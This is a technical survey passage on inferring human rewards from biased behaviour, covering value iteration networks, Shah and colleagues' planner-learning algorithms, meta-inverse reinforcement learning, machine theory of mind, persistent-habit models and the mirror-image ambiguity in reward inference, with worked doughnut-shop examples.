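A bias can distort these weights. Suppose a step up goes straight 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, and γ is 0.9. A correct planner multiplies the value of the square above by 0.72 and the value of each square to the side by 0.09. The walker with an illusion of control, who thinks she goes straight 97% of the time, plans as if those weights were 0.87 and 0.01. A network trained on her behaviour could learn her weights without anyone telling it about the bias.

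The network's weights are the same on every square, so they can't represent a wall that blocks a move in one place and not in another. Tamar and colleagues found that their network compensated by giving obstacles a very low internal reward. Each round also carries information only to nearby squares. In some experiments, Tamar and colleagues used 10 rounds for 8 by 8 grids and 20 for 16 by 16 grids. Shah and colleagues used 10 rounds for 14 by 14 grids, where a reward can be more than ten steps away. Shah told Filan that he thought this was too few for exactly optimal planning. When the network learned badly, he also worked out by hand what weights it would need and found that his version couldn't represent them. It did much better after he added another layer to the part that handles rewards.

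### Two algorithms

Both algorithms measure how far the network's policies are from the person's using the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal L(\theta, R) = -\sum_i \sum_s \sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\,\log f_\theta(a \mid s;\, w_i, r_i).$$

Here f is the network, θ its weights, and π_i the person's policy in task i, which has world w_i and reward function r_i. The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the actions the person takes. Because every part of the network is differentiable, gradient descent can reduce the loss by changing the weights, the rewards, or both at once.

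Algorithm 1 relies on Assumption 2b and has two lines:

1. Take the tasks with known rewards, hold those rewards fixed, and adjust the weights until the network reproduces the person's policies.
2. Freeze the weights. In each remaining task, adjust the rewards until the network reproduces her policy there, and return those rewards.

Algorithm 2 relies on Assumption 2a and knows none of the person's rewards:

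1. Generate random worlds and reward functions.
2. Compute the optimal policy for each.
3. Train the network to reproduce these optimal policies.
4. Freeze the network and infer a first set of rewards from the person's policies, as if she were optimal.
5. Starting from this network and these rewards, adjust both together to fit her policies better.
6. Return the rewards.

The hope is that step 5 will move the network just far enough from optimal planning to capture the person's biases, but nothing in the loss keeps it close to optimal. Filan objected that how strongly the method assumes near-optimal planning then depends on incidental choices, such as how long the training runs. He asked why Shah hadn't penalised the network for moving away from the optimal weights. Shah agreed that a penalty would be easier to control, but he had first tried just starting from those weights, and that had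 worked reasonably well.

### Twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on random grids with seven reward squares, some with negative rewards. The person could reach all seven, and walls filled at most half of each grid. They simulated twelve people. The first six were an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident planner and an underconfident planner. The other six planned in the same ways but chose their actions by the noisy-rational rule.

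For each of the twelve, the robot received 8,000 complete policies, each giving the person's action on every square, including squares she would never visit. Algorithm 1 learned the planner from 7,000 of them, with their rewards, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received all 8,000 without rewards and simulated another 7,000 optimal policies to start from. The team repeated everything with ten random seeds.

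They scored an inferred reward function by planning perfectly with it and measuring how much of the attainable true reward the resulting policy earned. Shah told Filan that a robot mostly needed to find the best square to do well, though knowing which rewards it could pick up on the way also helped.

To represent the usual assumptions, they trained the same network on simulated people who were either optimal or noisily rational, then used it to infer rewards. A better network therefore couldn't explain any advantage the learning algorithms had over these baselines. The table gives the average share of the attainable reward. The first two columns average the paper's individual results for the six people in each group.

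| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (optimal start) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, no network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, both learning algorithms did better than both standard assumptions, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But for people without noise, the algorithms did no better than the network that assumed optimality. The team suggests this is because these people still reach the best square in the end, so a robot that assumes they are optimal can find it too.

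Assuming optimality works badly when people's choices are noisy, and it earned only 8.5% for the noisily rational person with no other bias. A likely reason is that a network trained on optimal people predicts nearly certain choices. If the real person goes up 40% of the time and left 30%, the robot can match her choices only by inferring strange rewards that make the two directions almost equally good.

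Much of what the algorithms learned may therefore have been whether the person was noisy. A robot that assumed the six people without noise were optimal and the six with noise were noisily rational would have averaged 85.7%, and Algorithm 2 beat that by less than a point. Algorithm 1 beat it by nearly four points, almost entirely because of two people, the noisy hyperbolic discounters. It earned 98.5% for the naive one and 98.8% for the sophisticated one, while assuming noisy rationality earned 77.3% and 74.5%. Algorithm 1 does seem to have learned about temptation in these two cases. Algorithm 2 didn't, since it earned 75.8% and 77.0% for them.

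Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. The average difference is only about three points, partly because Algorithm 1 did worse than Algorithm 2 for overconfident people. Algorithm 1 also did not start by assuming that the person plans optimally, although a robot could use both that assumption and known rewards.

The team also ran Algorithm 2 without the first four steps, so that the network and the rewards both started from scratch. It earned 2.6%. Good and bad squares were roughly balanced in these worlds, so a robot that made up its rewards would earn about zero. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in theory therefore ruined the method in practice. (The paper lists exactly 2.6%, with the same margin of error, for each of the twelve people, which is odd for twelve separate experiments. A variant that trained the network and the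 rewards in turn instead of together varied more, but it averaged −3.9%.)

### Whether approximate planning costs more than learning gains

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network in place of an exact planner. They tested this on the optimal person by replacing the network with value iteration, smoothing the maximum so that gradient descent would work. The exact planner earned 98.1%, compared in the paper's text with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2.

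The last figure, 86.2%, looks like a mistake. In the paper's full results, it belongs to a variant that trains the network and the rewards in turn. Algorithm 2, as the paper defines it, trains them together, and its result is 88.5%. Using that figure would reduce the gap from 11.9 points to 9.6, which hardly affects the conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the exact planner had the right model of the person in this test. Over all twelve people it averaged 71.9%, well below both learning algorithms. It earned 8.7% for two of the noisy people and about 48% for two others. The network that assumed optimality had scores close to these, so that assumption probably caused the low scores, rather than how precisely the robot plans.

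Comparing the exact planner with that network therefore gives a rough estimate of how much is lost by planning approximately. For people without noise, approximate planning loses about nine points, and learning the planner gains almost nothing over assuming optimality, so the paper's conclusion holds. For people with noise, approximate planning loses less than a point, while learning gains 45 points with Algorithm 1 and 38 with Algorithm 2, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes.

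The results leave out a stronger comparison, an exact planner that assumes noisy rationality. Shah told Filan that it would do better than the network version, which averaged 79.7%. If exact planning added the same nine points, the exact planner would reach about 89%, level with Algorithm 1. If that guess is right, the robot gains about as much by learning biases as it loses by planning approximately. A designer would still have little reason to prefer the network, and Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known biases.

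### Better predictions, worse rewards

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted what the person would do on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The version of Algorithm 2 that started from scratch, which had earned 2.6% of the attainable reward, made the best predictions for all twelve people. It predicted the optimal person's actions 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the full Algorithm 2 and 62.0% for Algorithm 1.

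The reward score measures only the rewards, but prediction accuracy also depends on how the network interprets them. When the network and the rewards are both learned from scratch, the network can learn any interpretation that predicts accurately, such as treating low numbers as good and high numbers as bad. Its predictions would be just as accurate, but a robot that planned to maximize those rewards would head for the worst square on the grid.

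The exact planner, by contrast, earned 98.1% of the reward for the optimal person but predicted only 25.7% of her actions. Guessing randomly among the five available actions would get 20% right. Ties between equally good actions explain some of this. If the café is three squares up and three to the right, she can start in either direction, and knowing that she wants coffee doesn't reveal which she will choose. But ties alone probably wouldn't bring the accuracy so close to that of guessing.

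Tamar and colleagues had already found that accuracy on individual steps can be misleading. On their largest grids, a more conventional network had a slightly lower prediction error than the value iteration network, 0.09 compared with 0.11. But when the networks were used to navigate all the way to the goal, the conventional one reached it 76.6% of the time and the value iteration network 97% of the time. An error beside an obstacle can end the trip, even though a similar error in open space may be harmless.

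### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues later trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner (*Supervised Reward Inference*, 2025). The network learns from examples of behaviour for which the rewards are known, much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs.

Schwarzer and colleagues reran the 2019 test on all twelve kinds of simulated person, giving the network a complete policy and having it predict the map of rewards. The network scored close to the maximum for every kind and matched or beat Algorithm 1 on each. They suspect that Algorithm 1 loses accuracy because it must first imitate the person with a value iteration network and then work backwards through that imperfect imitation. If they are right, much of the lost accuracy in 2019 came from using a planner as an intermediate step, not from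 learning about biases from data.

The method also worked on simulated robot arms, where value iteration on a grid isn't possible. In one test, the arm in the demonstrations reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A second robot, trained on the inferred rewards, moved the object 82% of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrations made no progress. The network could even learn from arms that reached for a point systematically displaced from the goal, as long as the displacement still revealed where the goal was. When the rewards are known, a model can learn how a person plans just as easily if she consistently does the opposite of what she wants.

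But the method needs those rewards. In the main experiments, the network trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their reward. When it trained on 80 tasks with 100 labelled states in each, a robot that learned to reach for a target from misleading demonstrations got only halfway there. On the harder job of picking up and placing an object, the robot made almost no progress. Some inferred reward functions also had false peaks in regions without labels, where a robot optimising them could get stuck.

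Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the method approaches the best possible estimate given the behaviour. The proof assumes that new people behave like those in the training data, so it offers no guarantee for someone with an unfamiliar bias. Since the method returns rewards but not a planner, it also can't predict how a person will respond when the robot reminds her of something or opens a door for her, and a robot in an assistance game needs those predictions.

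### The proposal to learn a prior over planners

Shah and colleagues admitted that Assumption 1 is strong, then suggested using meta-learning "to learn a prior over planners", but didn't say how. They also proposed inferring the person's beliefs, and pointed to existing methods for doing so.

Their experiment shows why a prior would help. Algorithm 1 needed 7,000 complete policies to train each network on one simulated person. Each grid had at least 98 open squares, so the policies contained at least 686,000 choices, all by a person whose goals the robot already knew. No real person could supply that much data, so a robot would have to learn most of what it knows about planning from data on other people.

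Algorithm 2 starts from the assumption that people plan optimally, which acts as a crude prior, and training then adapts it to one person. Meta-learning could replace this starting point with one learned from many people. Accurate action prediction after adaptation would not be enough to show that the learned starting point is good, because the method that predicted actions best inferred useless rewards. A better test would compare the inferred rewards with known rewards for some of the people.

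By the time he spoke to Filan in 2020, Shah had lost confidence in the wider aim. He had begun the work believing that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so the task was to give it the right one. He was now fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly wouldn't work, and he wouldn't bet on the paper mattering for the safety of very advanced AI. He preferred systems that remain unsure what people want and check with them as they go, which he thought assistance games described well. Such a system would still have to allow for people's biases. But if it were asked to plan a city, he expected it to learn mostly from books, earlier plans and surveys of the future residents, with much less than a fifth of its work being to infer goals from how people behave.

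## Meta-learning a prior over goals and over ways of deciding

Shah and colleagues proposed learning a prior over planners after several groups had already worked on inferring rewards from many tasks at once. They pointed out that none of the work they cited had tried to infer systematic biases. Most of that work, and most of what followed, learned what people tend to want and assumed that everyone decides in the same way.

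### A population of goals and skill levels

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) was an early exception that let demonstrators differ in how well they chose. It treated each demonstration, with its own reward function and β, as a draw from a population. The demonstrations could come from one person doing several tasks, or from several people with different preferences and biases doing the same task. The robot started with vague beliefs about which rewards are common and how β varies, and refined them as it inferred the reward behind each demonstration.

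Their simplest algorithm works by guessing:

1. Invent a population by drawing a distribution of rewards and a distribution of β from the robot's initial beliefs.
2. For each demonstration, draw a reward function and a β from that population.
3. Compute the noisy-rational policy they lead to, and the probability it gives to the actions in the demonstration.
4. Multiply these probabilities across all the demonstrations. The product is the weight of this set of guesses.
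5. Repeat many times, then average the guessed rewards for each task using the weights.

The rewards in this model add up to 1 over all states. Otherwise, doubling every reward would have the same effect as doubling β, and the robot couldn't distinguish someone who cares a lot from someone who chooses carefully.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf considered the noisy-rational formula awkward and hard to justify, so they also built a version without it, in which the designer chooses a probability distribution for ε, the amount of value a person loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The robot infers the person's policy from her actions, calculates how much she would lose under each candidate reward function, and gives more weight to those under which she loses little. With long demonstrations, this version learned much faster than the guessing algorithm, because few random guesses fit a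 long series of actions. Kim and colleagues later used a similar idea in a method that takes a fixed limit on each person's loss.

They tested the models on a short chain of states with different rewards and on small random worlds. In the random worlds, up to about 20 simulated people each gave one 50-step demonstration. A robot that assumed they all had the same reward function got slowly worse as it saw more people. The robot with the population model got better, which suggests it was learning what the population was like.

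This is already a learned prior over planners, but the planners in the main model differ only in β, so none of them can represent someone who usually gives in to temptation. The model also assigns β to each demonstration rather than to each person, so if the same person gives a second demonstration, the robot uses the first only as one more example of what people are like.

### Learning what people tend to want

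*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner et al., 2019) applies the two loops of MAML to reward functions. Suppose a household robot sees someone carry a vase to the living room a few times. It has to work out from images that the vase and the living room matter and the colour of the carpet doesn't. Experience of other household tasks should help, because people often want objects moved and rarely care which floor tiles they cross.

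The inner loop compares how often the demonstrator visited each state with how often a noisily rational person would visit it under the current reward function. If φ stands for the parameters of the reward network and μ for the expected number of visits, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi L(\phi) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\partial r_\phi(s,a)}{\partial \phi}\,\big[\mu_{\phi}(s,a) - \mu_{\text{demo}}(s,a)\big].$$

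If the demonstrator goes to the vase more often than the current rewards predict, a step down this gradient raises the vase's reward. To improve the starting point, the outer loop has to differentiate through the whole calculation of the noisy-rational policy, which takes a lot of computation and requires known transition probabilities.

One set of tests used overhead maps. Each map had three objects out of a possible hundred, with one as the goal and the other two as obstacles, and the demonstrator preferred walking on dirt to walking on grass. The robot saw demonstrations on one map and then had to navigate another with the same objects in different places. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the meta-learned starting point did much better than the alternatives, even with objects that had never appeared in training. Learning from scratch performed as well at about 20 demonstrations.

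The other tests took place in simulated houses seen through a camera, with five demonstrations per task. On new tasks in familiar houses, the robot succeeded at carrying an object to the right place 52.3% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a robot that learned each task from scratch. For tasks that only involved walking somewhere, the figures were 90.7% and 87.9%. Ordinary pre-training, which looks for one reward function that suits all the training tasks as well as possible, did worse than starting from scratch. Before adapting, the meta-learned network managed only 6.0% of the carrying tasks and 35.3% of the walking tasks, so its advantage came from how quickly it adapted. (The paper also gives an overall success rate of 77.3%, which doesn't fit these figures. The results for the other methods imply that about half the tasks involved carrying, which would make it about 72%.)

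Every demonstrator in this work follows the same noisy-rational rule, so only the reward varies. If Xu and colleagues had trained their network on people who mostly give in to doughnuts, the network could have fit this behavior only by learning a prior that people like doughnuts. That prior would have made the robot quicker to misjudge the next person.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, replaced the inner loop's gradient steps with a short list of numbers, m, that describes the task. One network estimates m from a single demonstration, a second uses m to assign rewards, and a third uses m to choose actions. The reward network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the action network's, while the action network learns to make its actions harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's. This training alone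 could lead the networks to ignore m, so Yu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that improves when the first network can recover m from the action network's actions. The demonstrations were not labeled by task.

They tested the method on four simulated control problems, including a point moving through a maze and a four-legged "ant" walking forwards or backwards. After one demonstration of a new task, it did about as well as methods that only imitate. It did better than the imitators when the environment changed after the demonstration. In the maze, they moved the barrier to the other side, so the demonstrated route no longer worked. A robot trained on the inferred rewards found the new route and scored −9.0, close to an expert's −5.4, while the imitators scored about −29. When they disabled and shortened the ant's two front legs, the robot trained on the inferred rewards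 scored 153, compared with 331 for an expert and below zero for the imitators.

The demonstrators were programs trained on the true rewards, so again only the goal differed between them. But m describes whatever differs between demonstrations, which need not be the goal. If some people walked straight to the salad bar and others gave in to doughnuts on the way, the first network could assign them different values of m. The reward network would then give them different rewards, and the robot would treat a person's temptation as part of what she wants.

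Later methods of this kind let tasks differ in more than their rewards. In *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), starting states and transition probabilities can also vary between tasks. Each demonstration still comes from an expert at its task.

### Predicting different kinds of agent

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) let the way of deciding vary much more widely, but did not infer rewards explicitly. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute desires, beliefs and intentions to others. The team trained a network, ToMnet, to predict an unfamiliar agent's behaviour from observations of it. One part of the network summarises the agent's past episodes as a list of numbers, called the agent's "character", and another summarises the current episode so far. A third part uses both summaries to predict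 the agent's next action, the object it will end up with, and the places it will visit. All the agents were programs moving around small grids.

Each of the simplest agents chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. Nearly every agent in one population strongly favoured a single action, while most agents in another mixed their actions. When an agent has gone left once, Bayes' rule gives a 96% chance that it will go left again if it comes from the first population, but only 25% if it comes from the second. ToMnet's predictions came close to the Bayesian ones in both cases, although nobody had given it the formula. It had learned from a thousand agents how much to conclude from one action, and a robot would need to learn the same about people's mistakes.

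In another experiment, each agent planned perfectly and had a favourite among four objects, but for 20% of them the penalty for each step was so large that they generally took the nearest object. When an agent walked past a nearby object to reach a distant one, ToMnet predicted that it would seek out the same object again. When an agent took the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would probably take whatever was nearest next time. The agents weren't making mistakes, because the penalty for walking was part of their reward. But a short-sighted person would behave in much the same way, and ToMnet would have made similar predictions about her.

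The team then trained agents by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet learned from 120 of these agents and made predictions about 120 others. It received no labels for the kinds of agent, but its predictions fitted each kind. When the team limited how much information the character summary could contain, some of the summary's numbers came to represent the kind of agent and others its favourite object. The summary also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the team hadn't known about, which followed walls clockwise and anticlockwise. For blind agents, whose movements reveal nothing about which object they prefer, the numbers for the favourite object stayed at their prior values.

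ToMnet also predicted how agents with false beliefs would act. When an agent's favourite object moved while out of the agent's sight, the network tended to predict that the agent would return to the object's old location. It made similar predictions even when no objects had moved during its training.

These results show that a network can learn a prior over ways of deciding and adapt it to a new individual after a few episodes. They also suggest that it can store what an agent wants separately from how it decides. But Rabinowitz and colleagues could identify which numbers represented the favourite object only because they had built the agents and knew their favourites. And because they trained the network to predict behaviour, an assistant that relied on it would correctly predict that a tempted person will end up with a doughnut, but would have no basis for deciding whether to get her one.

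Later versions add information about other agents. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes one that infers an agent's social network from its past movements, then uses that network to predict where the agent will go with over 80% accuracy. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the approach to teams. Its predictions depend on the observer's own profile, because teammates react to what the observer does. A robot in an assistance game has the same problem, since the person behaves differently when the robot helps.

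### Deviations that persist

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) specified a prior over persistent mistakes by hand instead of learning one from people. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but she takes route A four days in a row. If the robot knows that she just wants to get to work, the noisy-rational model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's mistake as independent of the others.

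Laidlaw and Dragan apply the noisy-rational formula to whole policies instead of single choices. If J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π, then

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,J(\pi)\big).$$

The person draws one policy from this distribution and keeps it. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but someone with a slightly bad policy will repeat the same mistake. Each action is evidence about which policy she has, so an observer can use Bayes' rule to better predict her later actions. The formula also needs a starting distribution over policies, before rewards are taken into account. This distribution has a parameter, α, that controls how strongly people stick to one action in each state, with a low α meaning strong habits.

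The fork example shows how quickly the policy model's predictions change. Suppose the robot knows that the walker prefers the café, so going right is worth 8.1 to her and going left 6. With β at 1, the noisy-rational model gives an 11% chance that she'll go left, however often she has gone left before. If we count the reward from a single trip and set α to 0.2, as Laidlaw and Dragan did in most of their experiments, the policy model starts at 19%. The probability it gives to another left turn rises to 70% after one left turn and 93% after four.

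For larger problems, a neural network approximates the distribution, taking the state and a list of random numbers as input. Each list gives a different policy, and training favours policies that earn a high reward while keeping them varied. In a grid where someone carries apples around an obstacle, one of these numbers came to control which side of the obstacle she passes on her way to the tree, and another which side she passes on her way back.

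Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Noisy rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution predicted them nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of human play, although it had used no human data before the game began and each game lasted less than three minutes. It also produced better robot partners than noisy rationality did, at least when they played with a simulated human. Surprisingly, partners that could remember the person's earlier actions did about as well as partners that couldn't. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

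The method assumes that the robot knows the reward and that the person is close to optimal. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that a better human model will also improve reward inference, but they leave this to future work. At the fork, using the policy distribution would at least make the robot more cautious. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the walker prefers the café or the bakery. After ten left turns, noisy rationality makes it practically certain that she prefers the bakery. Under the policy distribution, with the same settings as before, the robot is 91% sure, and more left turns on the same route can never take it above 92%, because she might prefer the café and have a bad habit of turning left.

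### Combining the two priors

These methods vary different parts of the problem:

| Work | Do goals vary? | Do ways of deciding vary? | Does it infer rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf | Yes | Only in how close to optimal people are | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | Yes | Yes, including sight, memory and false beliefs | Not explicitly |
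| Laidlaw and Dragan | No, the robot knows the reward | Yes, through persistent habits | No |

None of the five learns a prior over systematic biases from many people and uses it to infer what a new person wants. We can state what such a system would have to do. Each user i has a bias b, which comes from a population and stays the same across her tasks. In each task t she has a new reward function r and a world w, and the robot sees her actions, τ. If D_b is the planner of a person with bias b, the outer loop looks for the parameters ω that make everyone's behaviour most likely:

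$$\max_{\omega}\;\sum_i \log \sum_b P_\omega(b)\,\prod_t\,\sum_r P_\omega(r)\;P_\omega\big(\tau_{it}\mid D_b(w_{it}, r)\big).$$

Here ω covers the distribution of biases, the distribution of rewards, and the planners. The inner loop starts from the learned distributions and uses Bayes' rule to update the robot's beliefs about one user's bias and rewards as she acts.

The sum over biases is outside the product over tasks and the sum over rewards is inside it, so a tendency that shows up in all of a person's tasks will look like a bias, and one that shows up in a single task will look like a preference. This applies Shah and colleagues' assumption, that a person plans the same way in similar environments, to each user separately. A lasting preference can therefore be mistaken for a bias, since someone who always takes the quiet street may simply like quiet.

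In a gradient-based version, the outer loop would learn starting weights for a planning network like Shah and colleagues', and the inner loop would adjust them, along with the rewards, to fit a new user. Such a robot can keep learning about a person who is unlike anyone in the training data, because the method doesn't assume that people fall into a few known types. Xu and colleagues' tests are encouraging, since their gradient method handled unfamiliar objects, while a recurrent network and a network that took the demonstration as an extra input both overfitted. But like MAML, the method settles on one set of weights, so it gives the robot no estimate of how likely each explanation of an ambiguous action is.

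A latent-variable version would describe each user's bias with a few numbers, as Yu and colleagues describe each task. It fits the formula most closely because it can keep a probability distribution over those numbers and carry it from one task to the next. It would need one set of numbers for bias, fixed for each user, and another for goals, redrawn for each task, and training would have to keep information about goals out of the bias numbers. It would also handle a person with an unfamiliar bias less well, because the network will tend to represent her as a mixture of the people in its training data.

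A recurrent network or a transformer would read a user's whole history and directly output a prediction. It is fast and doesn't need anyone to specify a planner. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a transformer this way on thousands of games generated from their policy distribution. But unless someone supplies the true rewards during training, the network learns only to predict actions. It also has no separate planner for working out how the user would respond to help.

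### A stop at the doughnut shop

An example shows what a learned prior would change. A woman is on her way to lunch, and the robot considers it equally likely that she wants a salad or a doughnut. Her route to the salad bar passes a doughnut shop. Someone who wants a doughnut stops there 90% of the time. Someone who wants a salad stops there 80% of the time if she is prone to temptation and 10% of the time if she isn't.

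She stops. If the robot assumes that nobody is prone to temptation, the probability that she wanted a salad falls from 50% to 10%. Now suppose the robot has learned from other users that 70% of people are prone to temptation, whatever they want for lunch. People who want a salad then stop 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59% of the time, and the probability that she wanted a salad is 0.59/(0.59 + 0.90), or about 40%.

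The robot then finds out that she had ordered a salad the evening before. People who want a salad do this 90% of the time and people who want a doughnut 10% of the time, prone to temptation or not. The robot that ignores temptation goes back to 50%, because for it the two pieces of evidence cancel out. The robot with the learned prior combines them as follows:

| What she wants | Prone to temptation? | Before | Stops | Orders a salad | After both |
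|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Yes | 35% | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| Salad | No | 15% | 10% | 90% | 4% |
| Doughnut | Yes | 35% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Doughnut | No | 15% | 90% | 10% | 4% |

The robot is now about 86% sure that she wanted a salad, and its probability that she is prone to temptation has risen from 70% to 91%. A week later, she walks past a cake shop on her way to get soup. The robot doesn't know whether she wants soup or cake, but it does know how she tends to decide. If she stops, it gives a 45% probability that she wants soup, compared with 40% for a stranger who did the same. The gain is small because stopping is weak evidence of what she wants when she nearly always stops. The robot would learn more by finding out what she had ordered in advance.

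The prior can also do harm. If nobody in this woman's town is prone to temptation, the correct probability that she wants a salad, after the stop and the order, is 50%. A robot that uses the 70% it learned elsewhere will put that probability at 86%, and it may steer her away from a doughnut she would have enjoyed.

### Why more users don't supply an anchor

The robot had to learn the 70% figure from other people, whose wants it couldn't see either. If 70% of people are prone to temptation, 74.5% of all people will stop at the shop. But 74.5% would also stop if nobody were prone to temptation and 81% wanted doughnuts. Advance orders distinguish these two cases, since half would order a salad in the first and about a quarter in the second. This works only because we told the robot that people who order salads in advance usually want salads.

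Suppose the robot has to learn that as well. It could then swap "salad" and "doughnut" in every statement about what people want and still predict exactly the same stops and orders for every user. In the swapped account, people who want doughnuts order salads in advance 90% of the time, and people who want salads stop for doughnuts 90% of the time. This account is absurd, and a robot that believed it would be 86% sure that the woman wanted a doughnut.

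Armstrong and Mindermann proved that one person's behaviour can't exclude such a mirror image, and the proof extends to any number of people. For each planner D_b, define a mirrored planner that reverses the sign of the reward before planning, and reverse the distribution of rewards too:

$$D'_b(w,r) = D_b(w,-r), \qquad P'(r) = P(-r).$$

For any user and any task, the probability of her actions in the mirrored population is

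$$\sum_r P'(r)\,P\big(\tau\mid D'_b(w,r)\big) = \sum_r P(-r)\,P\big(\tau\mid D_b(w,-r)\big) = \sum_r P(r)\,P\big(\tau\mid D_b(w,r)\big).$$

The last step only reorders the sum, since summing over every −r is the same as summing over every r. Each factor in the outer loop's formula is therefore unchanged for every user, task and bias, and so is the total, however many people the robot has watched.

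The mirrored population also makes the same predictions about new users and adapts to them at the same speed. Researchers normally check meta-learning by testing the learned prior on people who were not in the training data, and that test can't detect the mistake. Data from other users does help the robot choose between explanations once something, such as the advance orders, has ruled out the mirror image.

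A robot that knows how common each preference is can sometimes rule out the mirrored account. If surveys have established that 80% of people want salads, an account in which 80% want doughnuts is wrong. But when the two preferences are equally common, as in the example, reversing the distribution changes nothing. In that case the robot can also mirror the planner for one bias and leave the others unchanged. Evidence about what untempted people want then doesn't show what tempted people want, unless the robot also assumes that the two groups have something in common.

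### Where an anchor could come from

Researchers could include some tasks with known rewards. For example, they could pay volunteers to reach the salad bar without stopping and count how many stop anyway. If 59% do, and the robot knows how often each kind of person stops, it can work out that 70% are prone to temptation. The mirror image predicts the wrong behaviour on these tasks, because the robot can't reverse a reward it already knows. This approach applies Shah and colleagues' assumption of known rewards to many people.

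Learning people's biases from paid volunteers assumes that the payment is what the volunteers want. Someone offered five dollars may prefer a doughnut, and the robot would record a sensible choice as a bias. The method also assumes that people decide in the same way when researchers are paying them as they do in everyday life. A reward large enough to outweigh every other preference might also make people concentrate harder than usual.

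Simulated people are easier to train on than real ones. A designer can write programs with many kinds of bias, give each a known reward function, and train on as many as the computer can run. The inner loop can then learn directly from the right answers, as Schwarzer and colleagues' network did. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained their agents to report their beliefs, so that ToMnet could learn to infer beliefs from movements. They doubt that this would scale to the real world, where an observer rarely has such direct access to others' beliefs.

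This approach assumes that real people resemble the simulated ones. If the simulations include temptation and short-sightedness but leave out habits, the learned prior will leave them out too, and the robot will interpret habits as preferences. Chan and colleagues found that assuming a roughly right bias is often much better than assuming none, which is somewhat reassuring. The proportion of simulated people with each bias also matters. A designer who makes 70% of them prone to temptation has put that number into the prior by hand. Real users' behaviour could correct that number, provided that the simulations had already established what each bias looks like.

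The remaining option is to assume that people are close to optimal, which requires no labels. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf make one version of this assumption, and Laidlaw and Dragan make another. In the doughnut example, each person makes two choices, and a choice that goes against what she wants counts as a mistake. People average about 0.4 mistakes under the original account and about 1.6 under the mirrored one, so a robot that prefers explanations with fewer mistakes will reject the mirrored account.

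Assuming that people are near-optimal helps the robot much less with the people it most needs to understand. If a woman wants a salad but is prone to temptation, she makes 0.9 mistakes on average, nearly all of them at the doughnut shop. If she really wants the doughnut and orders a salad because she thinks she should, the same behavior contains 1.1 mistakes, nearly all of them when she orders. The robot would narrowly favor the first explanation. But if she passed a second doughnut shop and was equally likely to stop there, the first explanation would imply 1.7 mistakes and the second 1.3, and the robot would conclude that she wanted the doughnut.

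## Assistants that learn about the person while helping

Even with a good prior over people's mistakes, a robot has to learn which mistakes a new person makes while it is helping her. In an assistance game, the robot's actions affect what she does next, so the robot partly chooses the evidence it learns from. She can also change her behavior after seeing how the robot responds.

Suppose the robot is about to order lunch for a woman who is equally likely to want a salad or a doughnut. The right lunch is worth 1 to her and the wrong one nothing, so ordering now is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot waits for her to point at the menu, lunch comes late and the right one is worth 0.9. If she always points at what she wants, waiting is worth 0.9. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she points at the right dish 71% of the time, and waiting is worth 0.64. If β is below about 0.25, the robot does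 better by ordering right away.

The robot also does better to order without her if it is sure she is prone to temptation. Suppose it expects her to point at the doughnut 80% of the time if she wants a salad and 90% of the time if she wants a doughnut. Waiting is then worth 0.495. The robot's model of her therefore affects whether it consults her at all, as well as how it interprets her response.

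### A Bellman update for imperfect people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot can treat a CIRL game as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP where the decision-maker can't see part of the state, in this case θ. In their version, each decision consists of an action for the robot and a rule that gives the person's action for every possible θ. If the person has five actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 5^10 such rules, or nearly ten million, to compare at every step.

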